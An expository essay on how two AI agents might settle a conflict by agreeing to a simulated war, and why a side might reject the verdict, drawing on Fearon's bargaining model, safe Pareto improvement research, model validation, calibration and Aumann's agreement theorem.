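# When an AI agent rejects the simulation that was meant to settle a conflict

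## Settling a conflict by simulation, and when a party walks away

Two parties ready to fight over something still share an interest in avoiding the fight, because it will harm both of them, whoever wins. If they could foresee the result, they could accept it without fighting and keep what the fight would have destroyed. People have tried rough versions of this, the best known being single combat between two champions. Writers on conflict between AI systems have proposed a more exact version, in which two AI agents agree on a simulation of their fight, run it, and divide the stakes according to the result.

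After seeing the result, one of the agents may conclude that the simulation was wrong, because of either bad inputs or a bad model of combat. It may then think that fighting for real would bring it more than its promised share. This can happen even if the agent signed the agreement sincerely.

The *simulation verdict* is the probability of victory that the agreed simulation assigns to each side. A side's *settlement share* is the part of the stakes it receives under the verdict. In the simplest version the two numbers are equal, so a side with a 30 percent chance of winning gets 30 percent of the stakes. The *predicted loser* is the side with less than a 50 percent chance of winning under the verdict. *Reneging* means refusing to carry out the settlement after the verdict is known. A *model dispute* is a disagreement over whether the verdict's probabilities are correct, as opposed to a simple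 wish for a larger share.

### A simulated war in place of a real one

The idea of a binding simulated war came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in the comments on a post about cooperation and self-modification in AI systems. According to the post, sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. War wastes resources, so agents who agree on how a war would go should instead trade resources in proportion to the expected outcome. A second participant objected that political scientists know of two things that can push even rational states into fighting. One is *private information*, facts that bear on the outcome and that only one side knows. The other is the difficulty of making promises that hold.

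The author proposed that two AIs that want to fight could instead pick a procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real war in one percent of the universe, and commit in advance to accept the result. Both would gain by avoiding most of the damage. If one claimed a hidden advantage, the other could promise it a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the advantage. The author admitted being unsure of this reasoning.

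The objector replied with what they called an amateur's hunch. If agents know so little about each other that they sometimes fight instead of bargaining, they may also sometimes fight instead of agreeing to the procedure. For example, an agent with a hidden weakness may prefer to keep bluffing because it expects a good simulation to expose the weakness. An agent with a secret weapon may not want to disclose it to a procedure that the other side helped design. In both cases, the private information that got in the way of bargaining also affects the decision to sign.

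The objector suggested testing the hunch with a small game in which one player privately knows how much a war would harm it. In an opening move, the players may agree to a procedure that reveals such information. One would then look for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If war still happened with some probability in equilibrium, that would support the hunch. The objector did not solve the game.

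The hunch concerns agents who never sign the agreement, whereas a model dispute begins after both agents have signed and the simulation has finished. We need a model of what fighting is worth to see what the disappointed agent gains by walking away.

### What fighting is worth

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built the usual model to ask why rational leaders fail to find a settlement that both prefer to war, when war is costly to both sides. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Win or lose, each side pays a *cost of fighting*, *c*A for A and *c*B for B. War is then a costly lottery, worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B.

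The two values add up to less than 1, and the gap is the sum of the two costs. Any division that gives A more than *p* − *c*A and less than *p* + *c*B leaves both sides better off than war. This interval is the *bargaining range*. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 between them, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each player $31 to $69.

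Fearon measures the costs against the value of the stakes, so the same damage counts as a larger cost when the stakes are worth less.

The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can either divide the stakes or make up the difference with payments or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks these assumptions are undemanding, and concludes that rational states should nearly always have some settlement available that beats fighting. His two preferred explanations for why they miss it are the ones that came up in the forum thread. One is private information that each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate. The other is commitment problems, in which a side would have an incentive to renege on terms that both prefer to war. A simulation addresses the private-information problem, since it can take in what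 both sides know and return a single estimate, but it doesn't address the commitment problem.

### The lottery version and its assumption

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, later made the idea more precise. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (July 2024), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider AI agents that can inspect each other's source code and so make promises that the other side can verify. They give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. To avoid the damage of a war, the parties commit to a lottery that awards the territory to party A with exactly the probability that A would have won.

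The example illustrates what these researchers call a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. A lottery also has the practical advantage of working when the stakes cannot be divided. Fearon mentions the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne as one such dispute, and notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

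DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) still uses the idea, giving "simulated conflict" as one of two key examples. In this version, the agents first bargain as they would have anyway, with the same demands. If the bargaining fails, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of waging a real one.

Macé and colleagues add to their lottery the parenthetical condition that the probability that A would win is common knowledge. This condition matters a great deal, and explaining it requires four terms from the theory of belief.

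- A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent holds before it takes some piece of evidence into account. Before the simulation runs, B gives itself a 0.60 chance of winning.
- A *posterior* is what the agent holds afterwards. Having seen a verdict of 0.30, B now gives itself 0.35.
- Agents have a *common prior* if their beliefs differ only because their information differs. A and B agree on how any given number of ships would fare against any other, and they disagree about tomorrow's battle only because B alone has counted B's ships.
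- *Common knowledge* is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. If an umpire reads out the verdict with A and B both in the room, the verdict is common knowledge; if the umpire writes to each of them separately, both know it, but A may wonder whether B's letter arrived.

Reading the verdict out in the room makes it common knowledge that the simulation returned 0.70 for A, but not that A's chance of winning is 0.70. The lottery example needs the second, stronger condition. If A's actual chance is common knowledge, neither side can complain about the odds, because both see the lottery as the same gamble as the war without the losses from fighting. If only the simulation's result is common knowledge, B may believe that its chance in a real war is 0.45 and regard a 0.30 lottery ticket as a bad trade.

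Macé and colleagues acknowledge that agents may disagree about which odds to use. In a footnote, they imagine that A will accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while B will accept only a different lottery, such as one with even chances. They also allow that even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors, or different ways of reasoning when computation is limited. So the assumption of commonly known odds simplifies the example and is not a prediction about real agents.

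### How much error a side will tolerate

Suppose that A and B have signed, and that the verdict gives A 0.70 and B 0.30. The stakes divide freely, so A is due 70 percent of them and B 30 percent. Fighting would cost each side 0.10, a tenth of the stakes. Suppose too that either side can still fight, at the same odds and the same price as before the simulation. (An agent that had bound itself before the verdict would have no decision left to make.) A side that cares only about its expected return will keep the settlement if

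> settlement share ≥ believed chance of winning − cost of fighting.

If B believes its real chance of winning is 0.35, a fight is worth 0.25 to it and the settlement is worth 0.30, so B complies even though it thinks the simulation gave it five points too little. If B believes its chance is 0.45, a fight is worth 0.35, so B reneges. The break-even belief is 0.40.

The same arithmetic applies to the predicted winner. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.85, a fight is worth 0.75 to it, which is more than its agreed share of 0.70, so it reneges even though the agreement gives it most of the stakes. A predicted loser is not necessarily disappointed, since it may have expected a 0.20 chance of winning and learned from the simulation that its chance is 0.30.

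Since the share equals the verdict, the condition rearranges into a simpler one:

> believed chance of winning − verdict ≤ cost of fighting.

A side will therefore accept a verdict that it thinks errs against it by up to its cost of fighting. It has no reason to reject a verdict that it thinks errs in its favor. A side that fails the test is an *optimistic side*, meaning that, on its own information, it expects more from fighting, net of cost, than from the settlement.

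A settlement is more likely to hold when a fight would do more damage relative to the prize, because each side then tolerates a larger error in the simulation's forecast. If a fight would do 10 units of damage to each side, each tolerates an error of ten percentage points over a prize of 100 units. Over a prize of 1,000 units, each tolerates only one point, and few forecasts of anything as complicated as a war are that accurate. If the damage instead grows with the prize, the tolerance doesn't shrink. A side that would lose half of what it hopes to win by fighting tolerates an error of fifty points, however large the prize.

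The condition uses the agent's posterior belief, because the agent decides after seeing the verdict, which is itself evidence. Suppose B starts at 0.60 and updates to a weighted average of that estimate and the simulation's 0.30. B must give the simulation at least two thirds of the weight to come down to the break-even point of 0.40. With equal weights it ends at 0.45 and walks away. An agent that partly trusts the simulation can therefore still renege if its initial estimate was far enough from the simulation's.

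A party's attitude to risk affects whether it will keep to a division of the stakes, but not whether it will keep to a lottery before the draw. Suppose that B dislikes gambling, so that it prefers a certain 30 percent of the stakes to a 30 percent chance of all of them. Let B's satisfaction from a share be the square root of that share, with the cost of fighting, still 0.10, measured on the same scale. The certain 0.30 is then worth about 0.55 to B, so B keeps the settlement unless it believes its chance of winning a war is above about 0.65. Fearon notes more generally that risk aversion tends to widen the bargaining range. A lottery ticket with a 0.30 chance of everything is the same kind of gamble as the war, so B values it no more than a risk-neutral party would, and its tolerance before the draw is again only its cost of fighting, 0.10.

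### Whether another division would do

A reneging side rejects one particular division. It does not follow that it would reject every division, and the two sides might be able to save the peace by moving the line. Write *a* for A's belief about its own chance of winning and *b* for B's belief about its own. A needs at least *a* − *c*A and B needs at least *b* − *c*B. Both can have what they need if the two amounts fit into the whole, which gives

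> *a* + *b* ≤ 1 + *c*A + *c*B.

If the two agreed about the odds, the chances they give themselves would sum to exactly 1. The condition allows that sum to exceed 1 by up to their combined costs, which are 0.20 in the running example.

| A believes its chance is | B believes its chance is | Response to the 0.70 / 0.30 verdict | Least that A needs | Least that B needs | Parts for A that would suit both |
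|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | both comply | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | B reneges | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | A reneges | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | B reneges | 0.60 | 0.45 | none |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | both renege | 0.75 | 0.35 | none |

In the second row the verdict fails, but a peaceful division still exists because A could give up between five and ten points and do at least as well as by fighting. In the fourth row A accepts the verdict completely and only B is optimistic, yet no division will satisfy both. In the last row both sides are optimistic, which is called *mutual optimism*. This always rules out a peaceful division, because adding the two failed compliance conditions gives *a* + *b* > 1 + *c*A + *c*B.

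Fearon gives an extreme version of the last row, in which each of the two players in his $100 example feels sure of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. He also cites the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Before it began, Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates sum to nearly 1.5, so a settlement could have suited both sides only if the costs of the war came to almost half the value of what they were disputing. The disagreement had a basis in fact, since Japan had much better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its recently reformed army than any European power did.

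An empty last column in the table reflects what the two sides believe. There is only one true probability that A would win, and a bargaining range always exists around it, 0.20 wide in the running example. Fearon points out that rational states should know this even while they disagree about what that probability is. Two agents in a model dispute can therefore be certain that some settlement would leave both better off in expectation than fighting, yet be unable to name one that both will accept.

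### Walking away for other reasons

An agent can refuse a simulated settlement without objecting to the simulation itself, for example by never entering the agreement. DiGiovanni describes how an agent might stay out because it fears that the other side will bargain harder once it knows that failed bargaining leads only to a simulated war. One remedy is for the agent to take part only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been without its participation. The two agents may also insist on incompatible schemes, which leaves them with the kind of bargaining problem that the scheme was meant to remove. A further post, from 2026, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, sets out three obstacles to joining: the incentive to make higher demands, the danger of signalling aggressiveness, and the problem of selecting one scheme among many. An agent that stays out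 for any of these reasons decides before there is a verdict to dispute, and it breaks no promise.

Reneging by a side that accepts the verdict is harder to tell from a model dispute, because both happen at the same moment. If the stakes are divided in proportion to the verdict, such a side has little reason to fight. If B agrees that its chance of winning is 0.30, it can expect 0.30 from settling and 0.20 from fighting. If A agrees too, it can expect 0.70 from settling and 0.60 from fighting. Whatever the verdict, a side that accepts it does better by 0.10 if it settles, which is exactly the share of the stakes it would use up in a fight.

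B may still claim to disbelieve the simulation in the hope of a better offer. Fearon shows why A should give such a claim little weight. In his model, if a state faces no penalty for announcing its willingness to fight, it will always make the announcement that wins it the best terms, so the other state learns nothing from it. Likewise, A learns nothing from B's bare statement that its real chance is 0.45, because B would say this whether it believed it or only wanted a better offer.

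A side can also walk away from an accurate simulation because the result helps it improve its odds. Suppose A thought it was far stronger than B, but the simulation gives B an even chance. A may accept this as correct and infer that B has a secret weapon, perhaps a flaw that B has found in A's software. If A can find and fix the flaw before the settlement takes effect, its odds in a real fight become better than the simulation showed, and A then walks away.

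The lottery version creates the strongest incentive to renege on an accepted verdict. Before the draw, B's ticket is worth 0.30 to it and a fight 0.20, so B signs. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight is still worth 0.20. B now gains by reneging, even though its view of the odds hasn't changed. Self-interest would keep B to its word only if its cost of fighting were at least 0.30, equal to its chance of winning. A would be even more tempted to renege if it lost the draw, because it would gain 0.60 by fighting. A simulated war that the agents run once, with the winner taking everything, has the same weakness. Powell (2006), a political scientist, treats this kind of trouble as a commitment problem. Even when the stakes can't be divided, both sides prefer some arrangements to fighting, but states may be unable to bind themselves to carry them out.

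Offering the loser a second draw at the same odds would show which of the two motives it has. A loser that accepts the verdict would take the new draw, worth 0.30, over a fight worth 0.20. A loser that believes its real chance is 0.45 would refuse the draw and fight, because it values a fight at 0.35. But the winner of the first draw has no reason to offer another, so the two kinds of loser may look the same from the outside.

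## What it can mean that the simulation erred

If B objects that the model is wrong, B could be making any of five claims, and A would have to check each one differently.

- The computation was faulty. The program should have returned 0.40 for B, but because of a bug it returned 0.30.
- An input was false or missing. The program ran correctly on a list that gave B 80 ships, and B has 100.
- The model leaves out a mechanism. The list was right, but nothing in the model represents B's ability to jam A's communications.
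- The probabilities are not calibrated. Sides that get 0.30 from this simulator go on to win 45 percent of their wars.
- The verdict is out of date. It was right when the simulation ran, and something has changed since.

### A faulty computation

This claim is the easiest to settle. A and B agreed on the program and the inputs, so what the program should return doesn't depend on what either of them thinks about the war, and they can run it again to check.

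Such faults are common enough to be worth checking for. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how far to trust calculations of catastrophic risk, gives examples. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

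Rerunning the whole simulation may take more computing power than a neutral judge has. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a less demanding method, in which a client with little computing power gives the same program to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one is honest. A and B could act as the servers and the judge as the client.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind it. If two parties start from the same state and end with different outputs, there must be a first step where they diverged. Each party sends the judge short fingerprints of its intermediate states. The judge finds the first stretch where the fingerprints differ, asks for more closely spaced ones within it, and repeats this until only one step is left. The judge then runs that step to see who got it wrong. If each round halves the stretch in dispute,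 a program of a million steps takes about twenty rounds.

Arun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, where the judge ends up recomputing a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Two honest parties can still get different results, because computers round when they add, and different chips add in different orders, which changes the last digits. Arun and colleagues force every machine to use the same order, which made a small language model need about 60 percent more computing to run. *TAO* (2025) instead allows each operation a margin of error. In a simulated war, a rounding difference could decide an early battle and then the war, so A and B would need to choose one of these rules before the run.

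The guarantee fails if every party is dishonest. That is less of a worry here than usual, because an error that helps A hurts B, so one of them always has a reason to expose it.

A successful check establishes that the program returns 0.30, but not that 0.30 is B's true chance, and the method doesn't easily extend to that question. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how two competing parties could help a weak judge test the properties of a model, and notes that the known protocols for delegated computation do not seem directly applicable.

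### A false or missing input

If the list of ships is wrong, an inspector can count them and the agents can run the program again with the right number. The dispute over drought insurance in Malawi, described in a later section, concerned an input of this kind. The harder cases involve facts that only one side can supply. *Limits to prediction*, a background reading from Princeton, gives the example of a crime whose plan exists only in the minds of the people who intend to commit it. AI agents that can read each other's source code could learn more about each other's plans than people can, but only if each is willing to disclose everything relevant to the conflict.

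B may have a good reason to refuse. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes how revealing a secret military capability in peacetime can bring a state political advantage, while concealing it protects its usefulness in war. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt the rival could counter it. On this account, an exploit (a flaw in A's software that B knows how to use) is a poor candidate for disclosure, because A could repair the flaw soon after learning of it.

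Suppose then that B keeps its exploit out of the simulation, and the verdict comes out too low for B. B's complaint is true and it has the evidence, but showing that evidence would destroy the advantage the simulation missed. If B withholds it, A can't tell the complaint from a bluff.

### A mechanism left out

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, as their example of a model that failed although the theory behind it was well understood. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

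The explosion exposed that error at once, but nothing comparable happens after a simulated war. If A and B keep to the settlement, they never fight, so nobody sees what the model missed. Fighting would reveal it, but would also cause the harm the settlement was meant to prevent. Both sides therefore have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the model has a structural error.

How well the model reproduces past battles is one kind of indirect evidence. In 1996 The Dupuy Institute tested its own combat model against 76 battalion-level engagements, from the First World War to after the Second. A good result should raise B's confidence, but only to a limited extent. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that one can verify the purely mathematical parts of a simulation but never a model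 of an open natural system. Two errors in a model may cancel out, so that it fits the record for the wrong reasons. A model that fits the past may also fail once conditions change.

Different models can fit the same observations, and the observations then give no ground for choosing between them. Of the points Oreskes and colleagues make, this one matters most for a dispute over models. A and B could each back a model that reproduces all 76 battles, and the two models could disagree about the next one. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model is more likely to be sound if its successes are more numerous and varied, but the evidence may never be strong enough to make B concede.

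Oreskes and colleagues were writing about groundwater and minerals, but specialists in combat simulation have been no more confident about their own field. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 white paper on the US Department of Defense's combat models, Davis and Blumenthal complained that users seldom verified or evaluated the models well. They thought even the word "validation" was arguably inappropriate, because it suggests a precision that military science can't offer. The models may have improved in the 35 years since, but part of the trouble was that war involves variables nobody can accurately measure or anticipate. That problem could be worse for a war between AI systems, which would have few or no precedents.

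A second simulation would also help if people with different assumptions built it. Ord and colleagues recommend independent models because one may hold up where another fails. But models built separately can still share an error. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because he didn't know about the heat from radioactive decay. A second model from the same period would probably have left it out too.

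### Probabilities that are not calibrated

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the usual definition of calibration, under which events forecast with a probability of 0.30 should happen 30 percent of the time. Calibration describes a whole record of forecasts, so one war can't show whether a simulator is calibrated. If B fights and wins after the simulator gave it a 0.30 chance, that result should occur in three out of ten such cases even with a calibrated simulator. Distinguishing a true rate of 45 percent from one of 30 percent with reasonable confidence would take around forty wars in which the simulator gave a side 0.30.

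Such a record is hard to build up because each successful settlement prevents a war that would have been part of it. The wars that still happen are a biased sample. If predicted losers tend to reject the verdict when they have a secret advantage, they will win more than 30 percent of the wars they fight, even if the simulator would have been calibrated over all disputes, including the settled ones. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's forecasts of smaller and more common events, which for A and B might be contests with little at stake. If those forecasts showed a steady bias, the agents could correct for it in advance, an option that belongs with the agreement terms discussed later.

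A calibrated simulator can still be wrong about B. Suppose it gives each of ten sides a 0.30 chance of winning, when five have a true chance of 0.10 and five a true chance of 0.50. On average three of the ten will win, so the forecasts will match the overall results. If B is one of the stronger five, it has a legitimate complaint. Perdomo uses a stricter standard, *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to match outcomes within each of a list of groups as well as overall. To use this standard fairly, B would have to name its group before seeing the verdict, since a side looking for an excuse can nearly always find some group in which the simulator did badly.

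### A verdict that puts itself out of date

A forecast can become outdated before the agents divide the stakes. If a storm sinks ten of A's ships in that time, the agents can compare the new facts with the old inputs and run the simulation again. A change caused by the result itself is harder to deal with. For example, an unexpectedly even result might lead A to find and repair the flaw that B was counting on.

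Suppose that A expected a 0.90 chance of winning, the simulation gives it 0.50, and a repair costing 0.05 would bring its chance back to 0.90. Once A makes the repair, the simulation's verdict no longer describes the war that A and B would fight. War is then worth 0.75 to A (0.90 minus 0.05 for the repair and 0.10 for the cost of fighting), while its settlement share is 0.50.

Economists have worried about forecasts of this kind for a century. This is now called *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as prediction that can change the thing predicted. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this effect invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority. Other scholars replied in the 1950s that a forecaster can in principle allow for the effect by finding a forecast that equals the outcome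 it brings about. Such a forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

The hidden exploit can produce such a jump. Suppose A looks for a flaw only if the verdict gives B at least a 0.40 chance of winning. If the verdict gives B less than that, A suspects nothing and B's actual chance is 0.50. If it gives B 0.40 or more, A repairs the flaw and B's chance falls to 0.10. Any number the simulator announces will therefore be wrong.

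Perdomo proves that a forecaster who chooses at random between different forecasts can always avoid this problem, even where the outcome jumps. Here the simulator could announce 0.40 about 27 percent of the time and 0.39 otherwise, and both its average forecast and B's average chance would be about 0.39. But each announcement would be badly wrong, since B's chance is 0.50 when the simulator says 0.39 and 0.10 when it says 0.40. Perdomo also shows that forecasts that meet his standard may explain none of the variation in outcomes. And A and B mean to fight only once, so a forecast that is right only on average is of little use to them.

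A more practical remedy came up in another thread on the forum where the simulated war was discussed. One participant suspected that a neutral forecaster could settle a conflict only once, because of the problem of the repaired exploit. Another replied that the two sides should sign a treaty for every possible outcome before the forecaster announces anything. A would still learn about the weapon, but it would already owe what the treaty for that outcome required, just as it would after losing a real war.

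The first participant doubted that A would sign such a treaty, and built a small game to show why. War transfers 20 from the loser to the winner and also reduces the winner's payoff by 2 and the loser's by 10, so the winner ends with 18 and the loser with −30. B has an exploit with probability one half. If B has an exploit and A has not audited its own systems, each side has an even chance of winning, and war is worth −6 to each on average. Otherwise, A wins every war. An audit reduces A's payoff by 3.

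B moves first. It can hand over 20 without a fight, offer binding arbitration, or attack. If B makes an offer, A can accept it, fight at once, or audit its systems and then fight. Under arbitration, A receives 20 if B has no exploit. If B has one, a coin flip decides which side pays the other, so A receives 0 on average.

If B always offers arbitration, A gets 10 on average by accepting, halfway between 20 and 0. If A instead audits and then fights, it is certain to win and gets 15, whether or not B had an exploit. A therefore refuses arbitration, and B gets −30 instead of the −10 it would average under arbitration. No equilibrium has both sides always arbitrating. The participant found 17 equilibria, and war sometimes breaks out in every one.

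In ten of the equilibria, B always offers arbitration when it has no exploit and attacks two thirds of the time when it has one. Only one offer in four then comes from a B with an exploit, so accepting is worth 15 to A, the same as auditing and fighting. But these ten equilibria depend on A's threat to turn down a free 20 some of the time, which A would have no reason to carry out. If B expects A to take the 20, B does better to pay up when it has no exploit and attack when it has one, and then nobody uses arbitration.

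The game is a single example with made-up payoffs, and other payoffs might favor arbitration. In the game, A also refuses to enter an agreement rather than reneging on one. It audits and fights before any verdict, and an agreement binds both sides once A accepts it. If agreements weren't binding, A would be more tempted to leave after the verdict than before. If A had signed and then learned from the verdict that B had an exploit, it could expect 0 from complying and 15 from auditing and fighting. Signing treaties for every outcome solves the problem only if they bind A.

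### From doubt about the model to a belief about the war

B will seldom be able to prove or rule out every one of these errors. It has to decide how far to trust the model and what to believe about the war as a result. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. They point out that when experts calculate a probability, they really give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. To get the probability itself, one also has to consider the case where the argument is flawed. For B the formula reads

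> chance of winning = verdict × P(model is sound) + chance if the model is unsound × P(model is unsound).

The verdict for B is 0.30. Suppose B would put its chance at 0.60 if it knew the model was unsound. If B is 80 percent confident in the model, it believes its chance is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36, and it complies. B used the same weighted average earlier to update on the verdict, but the weight is now its confidence in the model. So B must again be at least two-thirds confident to comply, and at 50 percent it believes its chance is 0.45 and reneges.

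Ord and colleagues also break soundness into parts. An argument is sound if its theory is adequate, its model is adequate and its calculations are correct. They treat the calculations as independent of the rest, so the probability of soundness is

> P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

This shows when rerunning the program could save a settlement. Suppose B's figures for the three parts are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.90. Their product is about 0.64, so B puts its chance at 0.41 and reneges. If a step-by-step check convinces B that the calculations are correct, the product rises to 0.71, B lowers its estimate to 0.39, and B complies. If B's figure for the model were 0.65, B would renege even after a perfect check.

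Ord and colleagues use "adequate" to mean accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics is adequate for many tasks although it is not strictly correct. A simulation meant to settle a conflict is adequate if neither side loses more from its error than it would from fighting, since a side will tolerate an error up to that size.

B needs more than doubt about the model to justify reneging, because an unsound model might have overstated B's chance. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection in their own setting by arguing that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion can hardly be too high, so almost any flaw means that the true risk is higher. They accept that the objection would succeed against arbitrary estimates, and a verdict of 0.30 could be much too high or much too low. B therefore needs a reason to think that its chance is higher if the model is unsound.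 If B would estimate its chance at 0.40 or less without the model, it complies however little it trusts the model.

Ord and colleagues regard the probability of an outcome if the argument is unsound as the hardest term in the formula to estimate. A and B can disagree about it even if they trust the model equally. Suppose both give the model a 50 percent chance of being sound, but A thinks B's chance would be only 0.20 if it were unsound. A then puts B's chance at 0.25 and its own at 0.75, while B puts its own at 0.45. Their estimates of their own chances sum to 1.20, and the only division that leaves neither worse off than fighting gives A 0.65 and B 0.35.

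## Why agents with a common prior should not keep disputing the verdict

When A and B finished arguing over the model, A put B's chance of winning at 0.25 and B put it at 0.45. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem implying that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" in this way if they start from a common prior and their estimates are common knowledge.

### Aumann's theorem

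The theorem models knowledge using a set of *states*, which are all the ways the world might be, so far as they bear on the war. One state is the true one. A and B start with the same probability for each state, and then each makes its own observations. These sort the states into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same group. The groups are the agent's *information partition*. For example, if B has counted its ships, the states where it has 100 ships fall into different groups from the states where it has 80.

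An agent knows only which of its groups contains the true state. Its posterior for an event, such as a victory for A, is the share of that group's prior probability that belongs to states where the event happens. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every state in that group.

Common knowledge requires more. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout some set of states that contains the true one and doesn't split any group of either agent, so that each group lies wholly inside the set or wholly outside it. At every state in such a set, both agents know that the true state is in the set. Each therefore knows that the other knows this, and so on.

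Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, state the result for any number of agents. For two agents it reads:

> Let A and B have the same prior over a finite set of states. If, at some state with positive prior probability, it is common knowledge that A's and B's posteriors for an event are *q*A and *q*B, then *q*A = *q*B.

The proof has four steps. Let C be a set of the kind just described, with A's posterior equal to *q*A and B's equal to *q*B everywhere in C.

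1. C consists of whole groups from A's partition, and these groups don't overlap.
2. Within each of these groups the probability of the event is *q*A, so the probability of the event within C as a whole is an average of numbers that all equal *q*A. That average is *q*A.
3. C also consists of whole groups from B's partition, so by the same reasoning the probability of the event within C is *q*B.
4. A and B have the same prior, so there is only one probability of the event within C. Therefore *q*A = *q*B.

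The theorem applies even if neither agent knows what the other has observed. For example, A may have studied satellite pictures while B read intercepted messages.

### The argument against a lasting dispute

Applied to a simulated settlement, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before they learned anything, A and B had the same prior about the war and about the simulation.
2. Each has updated by Bayes' rule on everything it has learned, including the verdict.
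3. The resulting estimates of B's chance are common knowledge between them.
4. Therefore the estimates are equal.

If A and B openly maintain different estimates, at least one of the premises must be false.

The common prior covers more than facts about ships. As Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement*, it also assigns common probabilities to all the possible ways of weighing evidence. A and B must therefore have started with the same probability that the model was sound, and the same probability that B would win if it wasn't. In the earlier example, B put its chance at 0.60 if the model was unsound and A put it at 0.20. With a common prior, that difference can only come from information, such as B's knowledge of a flaw in A's software. A model dispute is then a dispute about facts that one side has and the other lacks. (Whether real agents would have a common prior is a question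 for a later section.)

The theorem implies that A and B will agree with each other, but not that they will accept the verdict, since they may agree that the simulation was wrong. Suppose the verdict gives B 0.30, and after comparing notes both sides believe that B's chance of winning is 0.45. B still has a reason to renege, but now A can see why. If fighting would cost each side 0.10, both would do better than fighting under any division that gives B between 0.35 and 0.55. They no longer dispute the model, but they do have a new division to negotiate.

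### Why a public verdict is not enough

Aumann's agreement theorem requires the two sides' posteriors to be common knowledge. An umpire who reads out the verdict makes the verdict common knowledge but not the posteriors, which also depend on what each side knew beforehand.

Fey and Ramsay (2005) give a small example of the difference in *The Common Priors Assumption*, a reply to two political scientists, Smith and Stam, who had argued that countries with a common prior must draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. In the example, countries A and B watch a new weapon being used in a war between other countries and work out what it means for a war between themselves. There are six equally likely states of the world, and A would win in states 1 and 2.

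| True state | Winner | States A considers possible | A's estimate that A wins | States B considers possible | B's estimate that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 2, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 6 | B | 2, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |

The outcome of the other war is consistent with states 1, 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the true state is 2. Both countries then know that outcome, because every state that either considers possible is one of these four. A gives itself a chance of 1/2, but B gives A 1/3 and itself 2/3. They disagree even though they have the same prior, reason correctly, and know the same fact about the other war.

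The theorem doesn't apply, because B doesn't know A's estimate. B thinks the true state may be 5, and in state 5 A would be sure of losing.

In this example the outcome of the other war is not common knowledge, because each country watched it from afar. A verdict read out by an umpire would be common knowledge, but it may not bring the countries closer to agreement. Fey and Ramsay continue the example by letting both countries learn whether the true state is 6. Suppose they learn this from a simulation, whose public report rules out state 6. A now knows that the true state is 2 and is certain that it will win. B knows only that the state is 2 or 5, and gives A a 1/2 chance of winning. The report has widened the gap between their estimates of A's chances from 1/6 to 1/2. The chances they give themselves now sum to 1.5, so no division would satisfy both unless their combined costs of fighting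 were at least half of the stakes.

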